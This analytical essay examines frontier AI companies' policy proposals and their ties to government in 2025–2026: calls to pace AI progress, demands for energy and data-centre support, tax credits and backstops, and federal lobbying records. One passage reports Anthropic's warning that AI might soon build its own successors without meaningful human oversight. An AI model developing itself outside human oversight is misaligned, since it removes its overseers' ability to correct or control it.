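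OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out who would pay into the fund, which is meant to spread the gains from AI. If the companies contributed shares, the government would become a part-owner of them, and voters would receive less money whenever a regulator held back a profitable model. The state could therefore become more reluctant to restrain the companies. Guaranteeing everyone access to AI poses a similar problem, because the government would probably have to buy much of it from the frontier developers.

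Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The accusation was stronger in April than in June, when OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations. Axios complained that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that Congress is unlikely to pass them. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was concentrating on the states because the chances were better there.

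Amodei was more specific about who would pay. In his June essay he suggested wage insurance for people forced into worse jobs and, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. Those taxes would fall on Anthropic and its founders, but they are no closer to becoming law than OpenAI's fund.

### The turn towards slowing down

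OpenAI had suggested limiting the speed of AI progress long before 2026. Its May 2023 blog post calling for an international agency also raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow. The idea then largely disappeared from the company's policy proposals.

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause on 4 June 2026, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and paused some of its training as a result. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

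A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The petition had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country can safely do so alone, because the others would overtake it.

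Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the petition, so it was not a revolt by staff against their employers. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Axios gives two versions of his remark, one crediting the company and the other its researchers. The remark shows that he wanted Washington to think OpenAI supported the request, but it doesn't establish how much the company's management contributed, because he had an obvious reason to associate himself with a popular petition.

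Altman was less enthusiastic in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that people frightened by AI might want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a criticism of Amodei. Three weeks later, he publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down.

On the morning of 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis, but not Zuckerberg. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed by early afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

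Musk was returning to an old position. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, founded xAI that year, and then did not join the calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026.

None of the three who replied gave a speed limit or a date. Altman said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is expensive, so this is better evidence than a post on X, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons. The four had also picked a convenient moment, because Congress was under pressure to act before the November elections and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI, which would have hurt them far more than pacing.

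Amodei accepted that China limits how far American companies can slow down. In his view they can give up no more than their lead, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If American labs are L months ahead and slow to a fraction p of their rivals' speed, then

months until the lead is gone = L ÷ (1 − p)

At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year and a two-month lead lasts only four months. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance in July, so the time available may be short. Amodei's demands for chip controls and for pacing belong together because a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. The Trump administration drew a different conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week, "We can't pause," because the Chinese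 wouldn't.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election trick. The challenge is partly unfair, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it pointless to do so alone. But it is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, because in 2023 the company promised not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, and Time reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the promise. In November, Amodei answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. By then the companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord.

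### Advantages for the largest companies

Sacks's suspicion is an old objection to safety rules. A complicated certification process would favour OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over start-ups, because the large companies already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through it. In August 2026 Sacks called the idea of a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in the United States. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

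In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leader in front. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

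The companies reply that small developers would be exempt. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. OpenAI wants rules that don't lock "today's industry structure into law".

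This answer is good for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but less convincing for a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a challenger reaches when it crosses the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that has just reached $500 million and about 0.03% at Anthropic, based on its third-quarter rate. A challenger would still spend more on compute, which costs billions, so regulation would somewhat raise a barrier that is already very high.

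Some of Anthropic's proposals would hurt Anthropic. It wants fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and it does not want developers that follow the federal rules to be protected from state lawsuits. A company interested only in shutting out competitors would have asked for that protection, since large companies are the most attractive targets for lawsuits. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, though Khan notes that it left the standard of liability undefined.

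Khan thinks the largest companies could gain more from writing the tests than from the cost of taking them. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its measurements with developers, using data they supply, and the standards body Hassabis proposes would at first consult the labs about its tests. What the law requires would depend largely on who decides which results count as dangerous. Hassabis wants the standards body to build its own secret tests eventually, and Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers to examine, the government could do the work directly from the start, which would be faster than creating a private industry of assessors and harder for the labs to influence.

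## Demands for energy, chips and data centres

In 2025 Anthropic estimated how much electricity American AI would need, and OpenAI asked the US government to set a national target for new generating capacity. Both companies also listed laws they thought slowed construction. Their requests grew to include tax credits, federal land and a government-owned reserve of computing power. By November 2026, towns and counties across the country were voting to restrict data centres.

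### How much electricity

OpenAI first proposed "AI Economic Zones" in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. States would speed up permits for data centres and power stations there, and local communities would get a share of the compute. A year later the company sought a national programme, and on 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) asked the White House science office to set a target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. The target covered the whole country, including replacements for old power stations, rather than AI's needs alone. He warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 against America's 51.

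Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the American AI industry alone would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a two-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. Training by a handful of competing companies would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, and serving customers would take the rest. Outside estimates of AI's worldwide needs in 2028 ranged from under 20 gigawatts, in a 2023 forecast, to 117 in a more recent one, so Anthropic's figure was plausible but far from certain.

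OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts total US generating capacity at 1,251 gigawatts, which gives these proportions:

| | Gigawatts | Share of US capacity | Compared with US additions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's national target, per year | 100 | 8% | 2 times |
| Anthropic's estimate for US AI by 2028 | 50 | 4% | about equal |
| OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio | 8 | 0.6% | 16% |
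| China's additions in 2024 | 429 | 34% | 8.4 times |

AI's share of generating capacity understates the share of electricity it would use, because many power stations are idle for much of the year while data centres run nearly all the time. The United States generates about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 490 gigawatts. Fifty gigawatts of data centres running constantly at full power would use about a tenth of that.

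The comparison with China exaggerates the gap in new electricity supply, because more than 80% of China's new capacity in 2024 was solar and wind, which produce far less electricity per gigawatt over a year than gas or nuclear plants. Lehane's submission also gives the impression that the 51 gigawatts added by the United States were 12% of the world's new capacity. They were 12% of China's additions. If they had been 12% of the world's, the world total would be smaller than China's alone. China is still building much faster, but the figures come from an advocacy document and need checking.

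### What a gigawatt costs

A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion. OpenAI announced Stargate, its main building programme, at the White House in January 2025 with SoftBank and Oracle, and describes the plan as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. A Barclays estimate quoted by Black Engineer, more than $2.5 trillion for over 45 gigawatts, implies about $55 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told analysts in August 2025 that Nvidia products made up about $35 billion of the cost of a gigawatt. On these figures, Anthropic's 50 gigawatts would cost about $2.5 trillion, most of it for chips and the equipment around them.

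Power stations are cheap by comparison. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* lists $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation in Ohio, or $3.6 billion a gigawatt. Doubling the price of those plants would raise the cost of the whole project by only about 7%.

Delay costs the companies much more than electricity does. If $35 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each year they sit idle without power wastes $7 billion. This explains why the companies ask so often for speed, and why they can afford to promise to pay for their own power.

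### Permits, federal land and grid connections

The National Environmental Policy Act usually requires a federal agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and the study can take years. Anthropic wanted agencies to study data centres in general before anyone had chosen a site, and then reuse the findings. Both companies also asked for categorical exclusions, which exempt a whole type of project from a full study. Lehane also wanted faster decisions under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act.

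A data centre on private land needs permission from state and local authorities, and Anthropic counted their zoning decisions among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. A company that leases land from the Defense Department or the Energy Department needs a federal review but no local zoning permit.

Anthropic suggested a similar way around state regulators who delay power lines. The Energy Department can become a partner in a line, and because it has sovereign immunity as a federal body, a state regulator would have no authority over the project. Anthropic pointed out that the United States built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

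A new power station must then connect to the grid, which typically takes four to six years. Anthropic thought two to three years was possible. Lehane wanted the rest of the country to copy a Texas system that lets projects connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to cut back when the grid is near its limit. Anthropic wrote that, as a last resort, the president could order utilities to connect AI training sites under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic seven months later.

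These requests would shift power from states and towns to the federal government, and to the presidency in particular. Anthropic stressed that the executive branch could do most of what it asked without new powers from Congress. A company trying to escape government authority would be unlikely to make such requests, but a company might well prefer dealing with one sympathetic administration to dealing with hundreds of zoning boards. By 2026, however, the administration was no longer sympathetic to Anthropic.

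Some other developers have dealt mainly with state and local authorities. Louisiana's regulators agreed in August 2025 to let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, largely to serve a Meta data centre. In Memphis, xAI installed dozens of gas turbines and ran them before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. Building first is riskier than asking first, but an authority that then refuses a permit has to shut down a working business.

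### Tax credits and the federal "backstop"

In Lehane's submission, OpenAI also asked for Congress to extend the US tax credit for investment in chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres, grid equipment such as transformers, and the rest of the chip supply chain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the credit at 35%. If it covered the whole cost of a data centre, taxpayers would contribute $17.5 billion a gigawatt, or $175 billion for Stargate's original ten gigawatts.

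Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of materials and grid components. When a government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. Anthropic had asked for similar guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who hesitate to expand because demand from AI might collapse and leave them with empty factories. Lehane also suggested a national stockpile of copper, aluminium, processed rare earths and raw materials for chips.

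OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further than the submission nine days later, at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She said OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" help, as ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reported. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that federal guarantees, which she called a backstop, would "really drop the cost of the financing".

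She withdrew the remark that night, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Altman wrote the next day, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." He added that if the company failed and couldn't fix it, "we should fail". PC Gamer contrasted his denial with what he had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen on a podcast, that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". The podcast remark is ambiguous, because a government could act as insurer after an AI disaster without rescuing an AI company's lenders.

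Altman's denial covered guarantees for data centres but not the tax credit, which could well be worth more. If OpenAI borrowed the full $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, a guarantee that cut its interest rate by two percentage points would save it $1 billion in the first year, compared with up to $17.5 billion from the credit.

That Thursday, Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea, saying "There will be no federal bailout for AI," according to The Blaze. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. The next day, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration.

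Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote in a letter of 18 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in". She also said OpenAI had asked for Defense Production Act money that could support its data centres. This overstated the request, because Lehane had proposed the money for manufacturers, but her point about the tax credit was accurate.

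Friar's remark is weak evidence of a deliberate plan. A company hoping for an unspoken guarantee would be foolish to ask for it on stage, because a public request gives officials a reason to refuse in public. However, a company can become too big to fail without planning to. OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Whatever Altman intended, the danger to the public comes from how much the banks, utilities and suppliers would lose together if OpenAI failed.

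Sacks's argument also depends on competition lasting. Mukunda argues in The Star that investors' valuations of the AI companies make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly. If one did, no other company could take its place, and a president would find it much harder to let it fail.

### A government reserve of computing power

In the same post, Altman suggested that governments build a "strategic national reserve of computing power" for their own benefit. OpenAI formally requested this on 26 May 2026, when Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. He asked them to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running frontier models on national security work, and compared it to the country's emergency oil reserve. The October submission had included an earlier version, "Classified Stargate", which would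 use private money to build data centres for secret government work.

The comparison with oil leaves out the main cost of a chip reserve, which is that Congress would be committing itself to buy new chips repeatedly. Stored oil is as useful after ten years as when it was bought, but chips become outdated within a few years, which is presumably why Lehane wanted the reserve to be "refreshable".

Lehane cited a report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help the spy agencies catch up on AI. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that buys about 180 megawatts, less than 2% of Stargate's original target. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had announced four weeks earlier that Stargate had already secured more than its planned 10 gigawatts. (Securing capacity is not the same as building it.)

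Granting the request would benefit OpenAI, which wants to sell models to the agencies that would use the chips, but it could also make the government less dependent on the company. Lehane's example is Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory on which researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model. A government with enough machines like that could replace one company's model with another's, or eventually train its own. Lehane wrote that the compute should be "under government control", a condition that a company trying to make itself irreplaceable would have had good reason to omit.

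### The campus in Pike County

The largest project so far to combine several of these forms of support is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. It was one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department offered for data centres in 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about eight gigawatts there for 20 years, counting only the power used by the computers. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus, which will be on both private and federal land. About 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, well short of the five-gigawatt training sites that Anthropic had forecast for that year.

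The government's support comes mainly as land and diplomacy. The money for the gas plants is part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States under a trade agreement. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* reports that the American and Japanese governments will jointly own other gas projects, in Texas and Pennsylvania, under the same deal. Washington also requires SB Energy to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster clean-up of the uranium site, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet.

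Nvidia is providing something close to the backstop that Friar had wanted from the government. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reported that if assets at the site are later worth less than a guaranteed amount, Nvidia will cover the shortfall, up to $105 billion. OpenAI doesn't start paying until each part of the campus is ready. Private companies therefore carry much of the risk that demand for AI will disappoint, though a failure that large would also hurt people other than their shareholders.

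OpenAI promised Pike County a $40 million community fund, alongside $40 million from SB Energy. It also offered every Ohio college student $100 of credit for Codex, its coding tool, which comes to $84 million if every student uses it. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the campus would cost about $400 billion, and OpenAI's $40 million is 0.01% of that. The company expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $160 million invested. The county should gain much more from taxes, which OpenAI puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for state and local governments over the project's life.

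### Electricity bills and the votes of November 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres. It explained that data centres can raise other people's bills in two ways. A utility may have to build new lines and substations and charge all its customers for them, and the extra demand can push up the market price of power.

A company can easily pay for a substation that serves only its own campus, but a rise in the wholesale price of electricity is harder to repay because it affects every customer in the region. Suppose a region's existing customers use an average of 20 gigawatts and a new data centre raises the wholesale price by $5 a megawatt-hour. Those customers would pay about $876 million more a year, even if the data centre paid for all its own wires and electricity. Anthropic's pledge also covers such increases, but someone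 would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centre, and the company has an interest in a low estimate of the increase.

A large new customer can also lower bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. OpenAI points to Georgia, where it has agreed to cut demand at a planned campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when the utility needs it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that Georgia Power expects its customers to save about $950 million a year from 2029, or at least $15 a month for a typical household. But that estimate covers all of the utility's large customers and expected growth, not just OpenAI's campus, and it depends on those customers staying.

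Many voters did not believe such promises. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data centres, and voters in at least 38 localities approved limits or bans, according to the Thai news service RYT9. Two days later, OpenAI committed to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, protect other customers if it cancelled a project, publish construction plans and noise forecasts, and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It also asked lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory for the whole industry.

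OpenAI said it had planned the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is believable, since it had first promised to pay for its power in January and had announced the Georgia programme the day before the election. But public opposition was already growing by then, so the earlier date doesn't make the pledges truly voluntary.

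The pledge to pay has a large gap because it covers only future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). SB Energy will own and operate the Pike County campus, and has separately promised Ohio residents that it will pay for the grid upgrades. People near other leased data centres would have to rely on whatever the landlord had agreed to, unless lawmakers adopted the rules OpenAI proposed. OpenAI's promise of flexibility is partly a trade, because campuses that agree to reduce their demand may get connected to the grid sooner.

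Other companies have made similar offers. On the same day as OpenAI, Google promised to pay all the electricity costs of a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming. Microsoft had said in January that it would pay its full power costs and would not ask towns for property tax cuts. This promise is more expensive than most because local tax breaks are standard in data centre deals.

### Data centres abroad

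OpenAI offers other governments a version of Stargate through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it started in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) said the programme would help countries build data centres on their own territory and give their citizens a customised ChatGPT, in coordination with the US government. The company also wanted partner countries to invest in the wider Stargate network, including its American sites. The first project was a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 agreed to build. OpenAI announced smaller sites in Norway and Britain later that year.

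The host country gets computing power within its own borders, where its laws apply and where it is harder for another government to cut off access. But OpenAI still owns the model, and in the Gulf, the US government also decides whether the chips can leave the United States, so the Emirati government depends on both for its supply of AI. A host that fell out with OpenAI could seize the data centre, but it would struggle to replace the chips as they aged.

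OpenAI says it coordinates these deals with Washington and presents them as a way to spread American technology ahead of China's. That makes the company look more like an instrument of American foreign policy than an independent power. But it is also building its own relationships with foreign governments, which might be useful if it fell out with the US government.

### Which side depends on the other

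All these requests suggest that the companies need the state. Even the developer with the best model needs permits, land and grid connections to run it. A county can ban a data centre without understanding AI. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027 after the November elections, which suggests that local voters can limit a company valued at more than a trillion dollars.

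Warren's letter contains the opposite argument. A government that has leased land to a project, arranged foreign investment and counted on the tax revenue has its own reasons to keep the project going. Its officials might hesitate to enforce a safety law that would shut down the main customer of their largest taxpayer. If the spy agencies came to depend on one company's models, that company could bargain with them too.

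In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described how such a relationship changes. Before a company builds a mine, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host government offers good terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or change the rules. If this argument, known as the obsolescing bargain, applies to AI, governments will gain power over AI companies as the companies build data centres.

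Data centres fit this pattern less well than mines do. The building and the power lines stay put, but the chips lose most of their value within a few years, and a developer can move much of its computing to another site. The host, rather than the developer, may be left with assets it can't move. Meta's agreement with Entergy in Louisiana runs for 15 years, while gas plants usually last at least 30. If Meta left when the contract ended, the utility's other customers could still be paying for the plants.

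The terms on which a company can cancel a data centre project are better evidence of how much the public depends on that company than the size of its investment. If the company has to pay off the power stations built for the project, the public can let it leave without taking on that debt. OpenAI has promised such "financial assurances", and their value will depend on whether regulators can read and enforce the contracts. Similarly, a government agency is less dependent on its AI supplier if it could switch to another company's model within weeks and if the supplier could not turn off the model it already uses.

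A developer's reaction to a refusal would be even more revealing. OpenAI responded to the November votes with concessions, as a company that needs permission would. If it or another developer now persuaded the federal government to put data centres on federal land in the counties that had voted against them, the companies would still depend on that government, but voters in those counties could no longer refuse the data centres.

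## Lobbying records

The companies make many of their requests to the federal government through paid lobbyists, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires them to report this work every three months. Each report lists the company's spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects its lobbyists raised, the parts of government they contacted, and the lobbyists' names and earlier government jobs. The company does not have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill.

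Lobbying reports can also leave out contacts with government. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its report for that quarter (Anthropic, 2026) lists "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" among its subjects, but only the House, the Senate and the White House as bodies contacted. (DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The Pentagon is probably absent because the list covers contacts by registered lobbyists, and other people did the negotiating. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, so a chief executive can have dinner with the president without appearing in any report.

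Munis (2026) points out in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that the federal totals also leave out most lobbying in the states. Fees for advice can go unreported too. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its messaging on AI. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

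### How much they spend

These are the federal lobbying totals of three developers, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 5.99 |

Anthropic first registered its own lobbyists in March 2024. Its 2023 figure is what it paid outside firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The 2025 totals are sums of the amounts in quarterly reports. Anthropic's amounts come from Legilist, a database of filings, and OpenAI's come from Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier.

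Alphabet's spending is harder to determine because it files through several subsidiaries. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for the whole group. X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI in 2025, reported $190,000. SpaceX files separately and has lobbied on rockets and satellites for years.

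Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% on the second quarter. This count is wider than the table's. It implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, when the three companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million. The difference is probably the fees that outside firms report receiving. Companies already have to include those fees in their own reports, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. If the companies' own totals also rose by 23%, they came to about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

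None of these sums is large relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and took in about $16.3 billion, calculated by subtracting third-quarter revenue from the nine-month total in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). That is 22 cents per $1,000 of revenue. Meta spent about 13 cents per $1,000 in 2025, and OpenAI's second-quarter lobbying comes to 12 cents per $1,000 of its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI promised one Ohio county more than thirteen times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

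Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its lobbying spending, although headlines in 2026 focused on the growth in spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending had risen 344% in a year. Anthropic had spent about $1.09 on lobbying per $1,000 of revenue in the first half of 2025, and this ratio then fell sharply even as its total lobbying spending set records.

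The companies' opponents can afford to lobby at this level. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to pay for the music they train on, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025. Bloomberg Government found that an association of songwriters and music publishers spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

Lobbying costs the developers so little that the amount they spend is weak evidence of what they believe. A company that expected to become more powerful than the state would spend a few million dollars a year on lobbying, and so would a company that only wanted favourable copyright rules. The subjects that developers lobby on are more informative.

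### What they lobby about

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen bills. Most match the company's public positions. Several concern chip exports, on which Amodei wants tighter controls, and three concern AI's effect on jobs, which he often warns about. The report also lists energy infrastructure, child safety, two Senate bills on military AI, and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science.

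The subject listed in a lobbying record doesn't always reveal the company's position. For example, Anthropic lobbied on the renewal of the Defense Production Act. It had once suggested using the law on utilities, and the Pentagon had since threatened to use it on Anthropic. The company could therefore have wanted Congress to keep the law's powers, narrow them, or keep the part about electricity and narrow the rest.

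OpenAI discloses much less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists only a few general phrases, such as "cloud computing and infrastructure" and "copyright", and names no bills. In that quarter, OpenAI requested a data-centre tax credit and Friar made the remark about a federal backstop, but the report does not show whether the company's lobbyists discussed either. The law asks companies to list bill numbers as far as practicable, and older filings collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* did name bills.

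Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy, encryption and data flows between countries as well as AI, so comparing its $5.99 million total with Anthropic's $1.97 million exaggerates how much more Meta spends on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's estimate that lobbying firms across the industry earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 also includes money paid for other work, because firms don't have to divide a fee among the subjects in a report.

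Partners and trade associations do some of the developers' lobbying on infrastructure. Oracle, which is building Stargate with OpenAI, disclosed lobbying on "power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers", as Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times its spending a year earlier. A developer can pay for some of a trade association's lobbying through membership fees without mentioning the subject in its own report.

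According to Gold, AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter of 2026. Competition law could stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together, so a company that wanted an industry-wide slowdown would need an exemption or at least some reassurance. But a company worried about an investigation of its own deals would also list "antitrust" as a lobbying issue.

Higher spending did not reliably bring results. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) describes the act as requiring American chipmakers to serve American buyers first. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, and the administration approved sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which wanted those sales, had raised its lobbying budget to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In June 2026, at the end of Anthropic's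 highest quarter of lobbying spending until then, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that recent national policy has matched the wishes of the biggest spenders, several of whom opposed AI regulation by individual states before Trump ordered action against it. But Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying affected policy.

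### Lobbyists who used to work for the government

The disclosures give the most detail about the lobbyists themselves. Anthropic marked three lobbyists as new in early 2026. Benjamin Merkel had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Justin Maturo had worked at the Pentagon and then as deputy chief of staff to a Democratic member of Congress, a job he left that January. Anthony Cimino had worked for the House committee on financial services. Anthropic also has Republican lobbyists, including Jared Powell, who spent eleven years with Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to Legis1. It also pays outside firms with ties to each party.

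OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to an OpenSecrets newsletter. One of its early lobbyists, Tony Samp, had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored an AI research bill listed in the filings. OpenAI has also hired former Trump advisers, including Dean Ball. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that the company recruited from Meta, TikTok and Google in April 2026. Those recruits had experience fighting regulators for large platforms.

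Some influential hires do not appear in lobbying reports. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, went on to lead Anthropic's work on national security policy, but he is not among the lobbyists listed in its 2026 filings. Hiring former officials helps a company learn how agencies make decisions and whom to call. It also suggests that the company expects those decisions to keep mattering, though a company hoping to capture an agency would recruit the same people.

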